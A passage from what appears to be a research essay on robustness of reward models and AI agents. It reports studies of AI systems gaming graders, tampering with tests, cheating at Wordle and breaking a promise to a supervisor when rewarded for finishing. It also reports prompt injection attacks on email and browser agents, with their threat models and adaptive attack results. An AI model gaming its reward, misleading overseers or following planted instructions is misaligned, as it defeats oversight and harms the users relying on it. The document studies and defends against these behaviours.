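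Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) give some evidence in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* about which reward model errors ordinary training reaches. They trained policies against three leading reward models for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, so that the policies would exploit the reward models. People then compared the outputs, and in 18% to 24% of the pairs, the reward model had given the higher score to the answer they considered worse. In a separate experiment, with a large reward model in place of human judges, policies trained this way often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Only 1.3% of their answers to new prompts were clear failures, which scored above average on the target reward model but in the bottom 5% on the large one.

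A policy with a normal tokeniser can still produce gibberish. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay by the research nonprofit FAR AI, points out that language reward models have overrated gibberish even when developers kept updating them, so training needed a KL penalty. Bukharin and colleagues trained an adversary with a normal tokeniser that learned to insert nonsense into the middle of long answers, and one leading reward model scored those answers highly. However, that adversary had a special objective that rewarded it for finding mistakes.

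The particular sequences that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore unlikely to appear in a normal training run. Anyone who can send text directly to the reward model could still submit them, for example if a company uses it to filter or rank outside submissions. The sequences also show that a reward model's top place on a benchmark doesn't limit how wrong it can be on other inputs.

### Whether more robust reward models produce better policies

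Developers can respond to these failures with adversarial training, in which they add outputs the reward model misjudged, correctly labeled, to its training data. They can test whether this helped by checking if policies trained with the new reward model are better than those trained with the old one.

Bukharin and colleagues propose Adv-RM, a method that uses two reward models. An adversary gets a higher reward when the target model scores its answer highly and the second model scores it badly, as long as the target's score is above average for that prompt. This finds answers on which the models strongly disagree, and the target is usually wrong about them. People confirmed this for 79% to 100% of the sampled answers, depending on the target. The weaknesses varied by model, with one overrating answers that simply repeated the prompt and another overrating answers without punctuation. The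 method would miss an error that both models share.

The team added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad answers and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, even though the team trained a new adversary each time. Policies trained on the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the experiment with a large reward model as the judge, the policies' best performance was only slightly better. The main benefit was that performance didn't collapse when training went on too long, which matters because developers can't observe true quality directly and so don't know exactly when to stop. The procedure took three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

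*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that takes less computation and uses no second reward model. It generates text token by token from two policies, one trained to write good answers and the other trained to write bad ones. At each step, it picks a likely token that lowers the reward model's score for a good answer or raises it for a bad one. This should produce good answers with low scores and bad answers with high scores. The team did this for the 5% of training pairs they expected to influence the reward model most, and kept the variants the model misjudged.

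On two safety datasets, the retrained reward model was on average less affected by misspellings, repetition and other changes the team had not trained it on, with a slight exception for capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs, these drops are about three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance. Policies the team trained or selected with the new reward model were as harmless as before or slightly more so, as judged by a Gemini model.

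Some of this benefit is available without any adversary. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Zhang's team used, and edited them in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The edits range from paraphrases and typing errors to ten quotation marks at each end of the text. The reward models' accuracy often fell substantially, sometimes below the 50% expected from guessing. The model that ranked first on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

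One edit exposed a flaw in the benchmark's maths problems, where the right solution always gave the final answer in a box and the wrong one always gave it under a heading. When the team swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could drop from over 95% to 73%. A policy trained on such a reward model could raise its score by putting its answers in boxes.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores, by adding the term

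α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

to the quantity that training minimises, where x is the prompt and α sets the weight of the new term. Although the team used only paraphrases in training, the model also became more robust to the other edits. On the hardest conversation questions, the edits had lowered a standard model's accuracy by 16.6 points, and they lowered the new one's by 8.7. About half of this improvement came from lower accuracy on the unedited pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate on both.

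The team also used each reward model for best-of-64 selection and trained policies on the selected answers. Language model judges preferred the results from the new reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

All three methods helped policies somewhat, or at least did no visible harm. The evidence comes largely from language models acting as judges, which may share the reward models' blind spots. It also doesn't establish that the most far-fetched failures are the most useful to train on, since paraphrases, which are ordinary text, helped too. In the experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, a much simpler method that uses answers to unrelated prompts as extra training examples was a strong competitor to Adv-RM, although Adv-RM gave more stable training.

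### Comparing reward functions only on what can happen

Research on simulated robots gives a reason to exclude impossible inputs. In this research, a reward function scores transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. Researchers sometimes want to measure how close a learned reward function is to the intended one without training a policy on each. An earlier method for this, EPIC, relied partly on scores for physically impossible transitions, such as a robot arm jumping across the room in one time step. A learned reward function is not trained on such transitions, so its scores for them are more or less arbitrary.

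*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) used an approximate model of the environment to keep the comparison of reward functions close to transitions that can happen. Its measure was much better than EPIC at predicting how well policies trained on the learned rewards would perform. Including impossible transitions made the evaluation worse in this case, because a reward model's errors on them don't affect any policy.

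For text, the same rule excludes almost nothing. When a language model writes, each transition adds one token to the text so far, and every token in the vocabulary is possible, so Zhang's gibberish is as feasible as a good answer. The policy's initial probabilities, and how far training can shift them, limit what it will write.

A robustness claim for a reward model could therefore specify the optimisation instead of a list of texts. For example, a developer could claim that if a given policy trains on this reward model with a given algorithm until the KL divergence reaches 10, people will still prefer its outputs to those of the original policy. The developer can test this by running the training and asking people to compare the outputs. According to Bukharin and colleagues, the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness is a test of this kind, which measures how long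 a policy can train before it starts to exploit the reward model. The test is expensive, though, and people can miss small declines in quality. A developer can reject a bad reward model sooner by using a search such as Tiwari's, but only the training run covers the inputs that training would produce.

### Exploitable helpers and fresh human feedback

FAR AI's essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, generalises the problem. It distinguishes a main system, which will act in the world, from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it. A reward model is one kind of helper. The argument has three steps:

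1. A moderately well-resourced adversary can exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task, including superhuman Go programs.
2. When a helper's score is the training signal, the main system earns more reward by exploiting the helper's errors.
3. Training will therefore find such errors, even if the main system is unsophisticated, because very simple algorithms can find them.

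FAR AI concludes that a main system with an incentive to exploit a helper system, such as a reward model, may end up pursuing something its developers did not want. It rates this risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, and lower for systems that only imitate people and for tools that inspect a system without training it. These create less incentive to exploit the helper. The argument is about two separate systems, but an agent that plans against its own value function may have a similar problem.

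FAR AI is less concerned about weaknesses in the main system. If that system has the right goals, a weakness that lets someone trick it "would not necessarily pose a danger". This is a reason to require robustness to a wider set of inputs from reward models than from policies. This reasoning assumes that any single trick can do only limited harm, which may not be true of an agent with access to a company's servers.

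The main reply is that developers can keep collecting human feedback while the policy trains. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the reward model, the exploit appears among the outputs that people judge. They mark it down, the developers update the reward model, and the exploit stops earning reward. On this view, the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, and only until the next update. Poor robustness then means poor sample efficiency, so developers need more human judgements. People who hold this view expect larger models to learn from fewer judgements and companies to fix failures that make their products worse.

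FAR AI accepts that fresh feedback and the KL penalty both help, but thinks the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. The number of judgements required is also uncertain. A modest number may be enough if the reward model generalises from each correction. If people have to correct nearly every exploit separately, the number could grow exponentially, and developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the outputs directly. The results from Adv-RM are mildly encouraging, since two rounds with about 1,000 examples each stopped its own attack, whereas nine rounds of attack and defence did not secure a Go program.

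Feedback also works only if people can recognise the exploit. Anyone who read a few outputs from the Qwen run would have noticed that the policy had stopped doing mathematics. The Skywork run produced elaborate but flawed solutions, which a person could mark down only by checking the working or knowing the right answer. When experts can't easily check the work, a policy may learn to fool both the reward model and the people who correct it.

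The two sides also disagree about how much harm an exploit does before it is corrected. One concern is that rewarding bad behaviour for a while may leave tendencies that later training hides instead of removing. Defenders of the feedback approach think these temporary errors are mostly harmless. FAR AI suggests that after updating the reward model, developers can return the policy to an earlier checkpoint and train it again, which would reduce the problem whichever side is right. This only requires that the same exploit not work on the reward model twice. If the retrained policy behaves very differently from the first one, developers can also use the difference to locate the exploit. However, they have to repeat part of the training after every correction.

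## Whether an agent seeks out errors in its own values

A reward model is usually separate from the policy it trains, and developers can stop using it when training ends. But some agents contain a scorer, called a value function, that they use whenever they plan. KataGo, for example, estimates its chance of winning from the positions its search reaches. If the value function contains errors, the agent's own planning might find them, much as training finds errors in a reward model. Robustness claims for policies would then have to cover inputs found by adversarial search even without an attacker, because the agent itself would be doing the searching.

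### The planner argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A capable agent decides what to do by searching for plans that its value function scores highly.
2. The value function has errors, so it overrates some plans.
3. Some overrated plans score higher than every plan the designers would approve of.
4. The search is good enough to find one of them.

If all four premises are true, the agent will carry out a plan that it overrates. A more capable agent is at greater risk because a better search makes the fourth premise more likely to be true.

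Alignment researchers who debated this argument online used the example of an agent designed to make as many diamonds as possible. Suppose its value function also counts "liemonds", hypothetical fakes that it can't distinguish from real diamonds. Liemonds are much easier to make, so the best liemond plan scores many times higher than the best diamond plan, and an agent that searches for the highest score will make liemonds.

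The third premise assumes more than it seems to. The option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, an effect known as the optimiser's curse, but moderate errors do not make it a bad choice. Suppose that each plan's true value and the agent's error about it are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest sum of the two. On average, half of the winning score is true value and half is error. With three plans, the chosen plan is worth 0.60 on average and the agent overrates it by 0.60. With a million plans, both figures are 3.44. Searching more plans makes the agent more overconfident about the one it picks, but that plan is still better on average.

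The result changes if a few errors are enormous. If the million plans are joined by one with a true value of 0 and an error of 100, an agent that compares them all will choose it. An agent that looks at only three plans picked at random has about a three in a million chance of considering it. The argument therefore depends on how large the worst errors are and how widely the agent searches. The agent could discount suspiciously high scores, but a wide search would also find plans for which the discount is too small.

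### Pleasing a grader and holding a value

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, accepts the planner argument for grader-optimisers, agents whose main or only aim is a high score from a grader, but rejects it as a general rule. A grader is anything that scores plans, such as a reward model, a simulated expert or a formula inside the agent. For a grader-optimiser, a plan that fools the grader is a success. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. Turner expects the same failure when the task is to plant flowers, so the difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of human values.

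Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares only about how highly the mother would rate each plan. This child studies at first, but later notices that the mother rates any plan slightly higher if it involves being near the gym teacher, because she is attracted to him, and starts spending time near him. A much more intelligent version of this child might discover that some meaningless scribble on a blackboard would get an extremely high rating. The other child cares about working hard. This child can misjudge a plan, but has no reason to look for the scribble, because scribbling isn't hard work.

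Turner doesn't object to evaluating plans, which both children do. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using their judgement to have fun. Fooling that judgement would help only a person whose sole aim was to find a plan that sounded fun. Turner also accepts graders in training, since rewarding an agent for collecting diamonds may produce an agent that pursues diamonds rather than rewards.

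Turner and others give several reasons why an agent that values diamonds would mostly avoid its own errors. It considers only a few plans at a time, and because of habits formed in training, these tend to resemble plans that produced diamonds before. Making liemonds takes different steps, so the agent is unlikely to make them by accident. It can also think about how it plans. If it predicts that an unrestricted search for the highest-scoring plan would find one that fools it, it has a reason not to run that search, because being fooled leads to fewer diamonds. Finally, the value doesn't have to be exact. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will both study.

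One participant in the debate used image generation as a comparison. Suppose a program that has learned to generate faces produces 10,000 images, and we keep the five that a face classifier scores highest. The participant bet that all five would show faces, although a direct search for the image with the highest score could end in noise. Nobody ran the experiment, but the reasoning matches best-of-n selection. An error that the generator produces much less than once in 10,000 images will probably not be in the sample.

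The two sides did agree on one design for which the planner argument works. This agent picks a possible future h with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T),

where U(h) is its score for that future, T is a small number, and the sum runs over all possible futures. Nothing here favours familiar plans, so U has to be right about every future. Weighting each future by how readily the agent's habits suggest it would help only up to a point. As with a KL penalty, a large enough error would still outweigh the habits. An agent that considers only the handful of plans its habits suggest has better protection, because an error can't affect its choice, however large it is, unless the plan comes up. The disagreement is largely about which of these descriptions a very capable agent would fit.

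### Objections and replies

An agent may think a plan is good even if its designers would call it an exploit. Suppose an agent can study diamond production, study liemond production, or simulate a hostile superintelligence that might trick it. It can see that the simulation is dangerous and avoid it, but it sees no danger in liemonds because they count as diamonds by its own values. Similarly, someone who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can run their minds later. Evolution shaped that person's values by favouring the spread of genes, which uploaded minds do not have, but the person could still sincerely regard the plan as saving lives.

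Turner's side replies that an agent which values liemonds has learned the wrong value. That can happen with any design, whereas a grader-optimiser has an incentive to fool its grader even when training goes as planned. They also doubt that the agent would end up with liemonds, because if its idea of a diamond is vague, it will look up how people obtain diamonds and so find real ones.

This is a good answer to the claim that an agent will try to deceive itself, but only a partial answer to the objection. Designers care about what the agent produces, and a sincere mistake can do as much harm as a deliberate exploit. If designers accidentally reward pictures of diamonds during training, the agent may use all its intelligence to make pictures. Looking things up helps only while real diamonds are easier to come across than substitutes.

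New environments raise a related problem. During training, people can correct the value function when it overrates something, or the agent can learn to avoid the plans that caused trouble, but neither helps with a fake that was impossible to make in the training environment. Critics argue that even if the agent's habits rule out 995 of 1,000 liemond plans, a good search will find one of the other five. Turner's side answers that new environments are unfamiliar but not usually adversarial, since nobody has arranged them to mislead the agent, and that efficient planning involves leaving most plans unexamined. The critics respond that intelligent agents generalise, so an agent that can think of opening a print shop to earn money can also think of printing counterfeit notes. Turner's side agrees that the idea may occur to the agent, but sees no reason why training on honest work would make the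 agent favour it.

A further objection is that an agent learning to repeat what worked needs a reliable way to tell what worked. Many agents learn from a critic, a network that scores situations and uses those scores to train the part that chooses actions. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, the agent learns to favour blue, and when it later finds a bucket of blue paint, it may start painting. Repeated corrections might even teach it to look for errors. Suppose the agent stumbles on a new error every 100 training steps and people take 50 steps to correct the critic. For those 50 steps, training rewards the habit of trying odd plans. The correction stops the reward but may never penalise the habit.

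The reply is that training constantly rewards ordinary diamond-making, so the habit of trying odd plans should lose influence. The measure of success also only has to be right about outcomes that occur in training, a much weaker requirement than being right about every conceivable plan. Even this requirement can be hard to meet, as shown by the policy that learned to answer every maths problem with the same empty sentence.

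Both sides can cite human experience. Nobody's values withstand every possible argument or temptation, yet most people are never led to abandon what they care about. But some people do fall for scams or join destructive cults, sometimes through their own reasoning. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society would have many more chances than one person to go wrong in this way.

### Existence, reach and steering

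The debate tends to treat three claims as one: that an agent's values contain errors, that the agent can reach situations where those errors matter, and that it will steer towards those situations. The Go program KataGo shows that the first two can be true without the third. Its value function misjudged the ring of stones, which legal play could produce, but its own search seems to have led it there very rarely until an adversary aimed for it. This is mild evidence against the idea that search alone leads a planner to its worst errors. But Go is a favourable case, because a chance of winning can't exceed 100%, so a mistaken estimate can't be many times higher than the estimate for a good position. Self-play had also already given KataGo practice in the positions its own style produced.

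Language-model agents generally have no separate value function to inspect, so most evidence about them comes from the tests and graders that score their work. This evidence is indirect, because an agent can exploit someone else's test without being mistaken about its own goals.

A single example is enough to show that an error exists. The invented software company could show its coding agent a real fix and a change that deletes the failing test, and ask which is better. To measure reach, the company would count how often the agent's own attempts delete the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers cases in which agents come across a weakness, such as a readable benchmark script, through normal exploration during a task. The instructions do not mention evaluation or oversight.

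*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an experiment with the word game Wordle in which models could cheat by using the hidden solution. Each model played 20 runs of ten games and kept its memory from one game to the next. Models often took several games to discover the cheat, which suggests they found it by exploring. After cheating once, they were much more likely to cheat again. That may be a sign of steering, but some runs may have been more prone to cheating from the start.

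Agents sometimes attempt exploits that don't work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, checked 2,912 trials by fourteen models for attempts to raise their score without doing the intended work, and found them in 38 trials (1.3%). The highest rate for any model was 5.3%. One model tried to guess the private random seeds behind the hidden answers and failed. Attempts to tamper with the grader never raised a score, and only eight attempts of any kind earned a reward. A developer who looked only at successful exploits would have missed most of the attempts.

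Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, came closer to testing Turner's distinction. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. Like Turner's two children, a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The team therefore made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers some behaviour f and another party, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

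gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where R is how often the model does f, G is the grader and D is the other party. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. The team compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

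| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in the grader's favour also grew during training across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. On the four main tests, the growth in the grader's favour was clear on two and mixed on the other two.

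These results suggest that reinforcement learning can push a model towards being like the child who cares only about ratings, even if nobody designs it that way. They are weaker evidence that the model will search for a grader's errors, because it had already learned from the documents what the grader would reward. They also come from versions without safety training, so they don't show how common this behavior is in released products. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, adds that cheating doesn't prove reward-seeking, since a model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about rewards.

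Searching for a grader's errors probably requires some ability to predict the grader. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 on a measure of how well it had learned to predict and exploit a flawed grader, and it cheated in 8% of cases. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.60 to 0.65 and cheated in 45% to 50%. The larger models were probably more capable in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference in cheating.

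A more direct test of the planner argument would put one agent in an environment with a substitute that is easier to achieve than its goal, and vary how long the agent can plan. If the argument is right, the agent should choose the substitute more often as its planning time grows. If Turner is right about how capable agents plan, extra time should make little difference, or should help the agent notice that the substitute is not its goal. A developer who found the first pattern would have to state a limit on planning time in any robustness claim for that agent.

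## Attackers in the world where agents work

Whether or not an agent looks for its own errors, other people will look for them if they can profit from what they find. Someone who can make money from an agent's failure on a particular string has a reason to send that string once they know it works, so the failure makes the string more likely to appear. Robustness claims meant to cover only plausible situations therefore have to include some constructed inputs.

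### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in code. The agent receives the planted text along with its user's request and may follow both.

Criminals already send emails that target AI agents as well as people. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the security company Sublime Security observed a batch of fake invoices in October 2026, for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. The emails pressured human readers in the usual ways, with an expiring discount and a forged chain of replies, but they also contained text that was invisible to people and readable by an email agent. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security company, Barracuda, found phishing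 emails aimed at both people and AI assistants. Criminals are also developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected real injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 candidate pages. They asked three language models, twice each, whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. At least four of the six votes were positive for 58,036 pages, or 5.3%. A classifier or a keyword search had already flagged most of the candidates, so the 5.3% does not measure how common injections are on the web. In 24.4% of the finished benchmark's cases, the injection and the page had no language in common. Usually the injection was in English and the page was not, so many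 attackers probably paste the same text everywhere.

Other evidence suggests that most attacks are still crude. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers two searches of the web, by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Such counts are uncertain because, according to Google, research papers and security articles that quote injections cause a huge number of false alarms.

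Crude injections are therefore plausible for any agent that reads the open web or email from strangers. Whether more sophisticated ones are plausible depends on who might make them and why.

### A threat model for an email agent

A threat model specifies who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Schwinn and colleagues also include how much computation an attack takes. Each of these details rules out some inputs that a robustness claim would otherwise have to cover. If a threat model sets no such limits, an attacker can usually get past any defence.

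Suppose the invented software company also has an email agent, which summarises the accounts department's inbox, files messages and schedules payments.

| Question | Answer | Effect on the set of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it? | Anyone who knows the address | Includes emails from strangers |
| What can they change? | The text and attachments of their own emails | Excludes changes to the employee's request or to other people's emails |
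| What do they know? | How the product behaves, but not what is in the inbox | Excludes emails that depend on private details |
| How often can they try? | A few times on the company, but as often as they like on their own copy | Includes emails that only a long search would find |
| What do they gain? | A payment or confidential information | Makes emails that cause costly actions the most likely |

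*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) uses a similar threat model. The attacker gets one chance to place text in one outside source, and can't change the user's task or step in once the agent has started. Allowing only one chance protects the agent less than it seems to, because the attacker can practise elsewhere first and send only the version that works.

Attackers don't always need to practice on the model they are targeting, because an attack developed on one model can work on another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The team later reran a sample of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of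 the time, depending on the model.

The competition's threat model favored attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. In one scenario, an employee asks an agent for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker uses a fake marketing email to try to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Dziemian and colleagues call the attackers' success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That is reasonable in terms of what the attackers knew, but a more skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

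A threat model also helps to choose the quantifier. The attacker picks the email x, but not the employee's request u or the other emails e. The company's risk is therefore

max E[P(z | u, e, x)],

where P is the probability that the agent carries out the harmful action z. The average E is over requests and inboxes, and the maximum is over all the emails that the attacker could find with the time and money available. Averaging over x as well would be a mistake, since the attacker won't send a typical email if a better one is available.

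The possible gain determines how much searching is worthwhile. Suppose an attacker's email costs $1 to send, works on one company in 1,000, and brings in $88,000 when it works. The average profit is $87 per email, so a search that costs $10,000 pays for itself after about 115 emails. An agent that resists 99.9% of the time would not deter this attacker. If an employee has to confirm every new payee by telephone, fooling the agent earns much less, and an expensive search may no longer be worth it. The company can make some inputs less plausible without changing the agent's model.

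By the same reasoning, the coding agent's forty-character string is plausible if outsiders can submit code and would benefit from getting a flaw past the tests.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test replays the same injections against every agent, whereas an adaptive attacker watches what the agent does and rewrites the injection until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences.

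Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same 1,024 tasks. They first tried each injection as they had found it, then let language models revise it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in total. These are the results for four of the seven models:

| Model attacked | Original injection | After revision | Revised, to change the agent's answer | Revised, to make it change something |
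|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The fixed test was also a poor guide to which model was safest. The original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 about four times as often as against GPT-5.5, but the revised ones succeeded less than half as often. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked almost equally safe until the attacker adapted. For an email agent that can schedule payments, the last column matters most, and it shows the largest differences between models.

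Newer models are more robust, but not against the strongest attackers. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fall for fewer than 1% of injections replayed from the public competition. Kurakin's team then built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and see each other's best attempts. It had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker has to make the agent record a particular set of health readings. With Gemini 4 Argon running the attack, the results were as follows:

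| Model attacked | Scenarios lost within 150 tries | Scenarios lost within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |

When three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, they succeeded in none or almost none of the scenarios within 150 tries. A developer who had tested Argon only against those attackers could have claimed near-perfect robustness, but the claim would have failed as soon as attackers had a model as good as Argon. Developers should therefore name the strongest attacker they tested against when they make a robustness claim, and repeat the test when better models come out.

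The team chose harmless goals so that a model could not resist just by recognising that an action was dangerous. The figures therefore measure more directly whether a model follows planted instructions, but they may overstate how often a thief would succeed. Kurakin and colleagues reply that a series of harmless-looking steps can be harmful as a whole.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) suggests how much an injection's goal affects whether a model follows it. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 0.8% of injections with a fixed goal on the first try. It followed 13.7% when the injections aimed for an incorrect result close to what the user had asked for, and 2.1% when they aimed for a harmful result close to the task. Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern at lower rates of 0.7%, 3.4% and 1.4%.

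Success rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because some count attempts and others count scenarios. In the public competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least one worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate per attempt, 8.5%, and at least one attack worked against it in every scenario. The share of scenarios matters more to an attacker who needs one success and can keep trying.

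The choice of test cases also affects the measured failure rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some of the best defences on fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The adaptive tests were limited to 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, in order to save computing time, so the 50% overstates the failure rate over all tasks.

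Developers can avoid overclaiming by stating which attackers they tested. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method for resisting injections and limits its robustness claims to injections written without reference to the model under attack. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but in most configurations it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. They point out that this failure is not evidence of robustness.

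### When fooling the model is not enough

Most of these studies attack a language model, but users depend on a whole system. Whether an error in one component causes a failure depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

Suppose an altered stop sign makes a car's recognition network fail in 90% of video frames. The camera captures the sign in 30 frames as the car approaches, and the car stops if the network recognises the sign in any of them. If the errors are independent, the car misses the sign with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the network instead misreads all 30 frames on 90% of approaches and none on the others, the car misses the sign 90% of the time. The network has the same error rate in both cases, so a test on separate photographs can't distinguish them, and only a test of the whole car as it approaches a sign could.

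Agents also have surrounding protections. In their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that Google puts around its Gemini models. In a separate test with those defences on, a version of their attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%), far below the 97% in the main experiment. But the attacker was also weaker, had only 25 tries and faced different tasks, so the defences may account for only part of the difference.

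*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) provides better evidence. It tests Progent, a defence that works outside the model by restricting the agent's tool calls. Without a defence, 58% of attacks succeeded in simulated Slack tasks and 19% in banking tasks. With Progent, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent doesn't depend on the model detecting the injection, which may be why adapting the wording didn't help. However, the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and an automated search might have found a more effective one.

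Zhu and Yang's automated attacker succeeded in 77.1% of simulated Slack tasks, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automated method. They also tested a monitor that follows the agent's whole sequence of actions and steps in when it starts to resemble those in known attacks. The monitor reduced the attacker's success rate to 0%, but it had learned from attacks by the same system, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker trained to avoid it.

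A separate check can help even if it uses the same model as the agent. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models that followed an injection during a task recognised the page as an attack 74% of the time when asked about it separately. But these checks also flag harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model at this job, flagged about 14% to 15% of them, and blocking them all would make a browser agent much less useful. Smaller detectors that the team trained for this flagged between 1% and 7%.

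Google, which runs an email assistant, does not expect any of these measures to solve prompt injection permanently (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*).

### Training on cheap, unrealistic attacks

If attackers are part of the environment, developers will want to train on attacks. Realistic ones are expensive to produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on cheap, unrealistic attacks also protects a classifier against realistic ones. They compared three kinds of classifier:

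- **Text.** The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. The cheap attack changes letters, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". A proofreading program caught 87.4% of its successful examples, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's.
- **Botnet traffic.** A botnet is a network of hijacked computers. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes records of the botnet's traffic but keeps related quantities consistent with each other. The cheap attack was the gradient method PGD, and none of its examples obeyed the rules of the domain.
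- **Windows malware.** The realistic attack, AIMED, edits actual program files and runs them to check that they still work. The cheap attacks were PGD and two versions of a method called MoEvA2, all of which change only the list of features that the classifier reads.

The team trained one copy of each classifier on examples that took little compute to generate and another on the same number of realistic ones. The table shows how often each classifier correctly labeled examples altered by a realistic attack. For text, the last column shows results after training on examples generated by TextFooler.

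| Data | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
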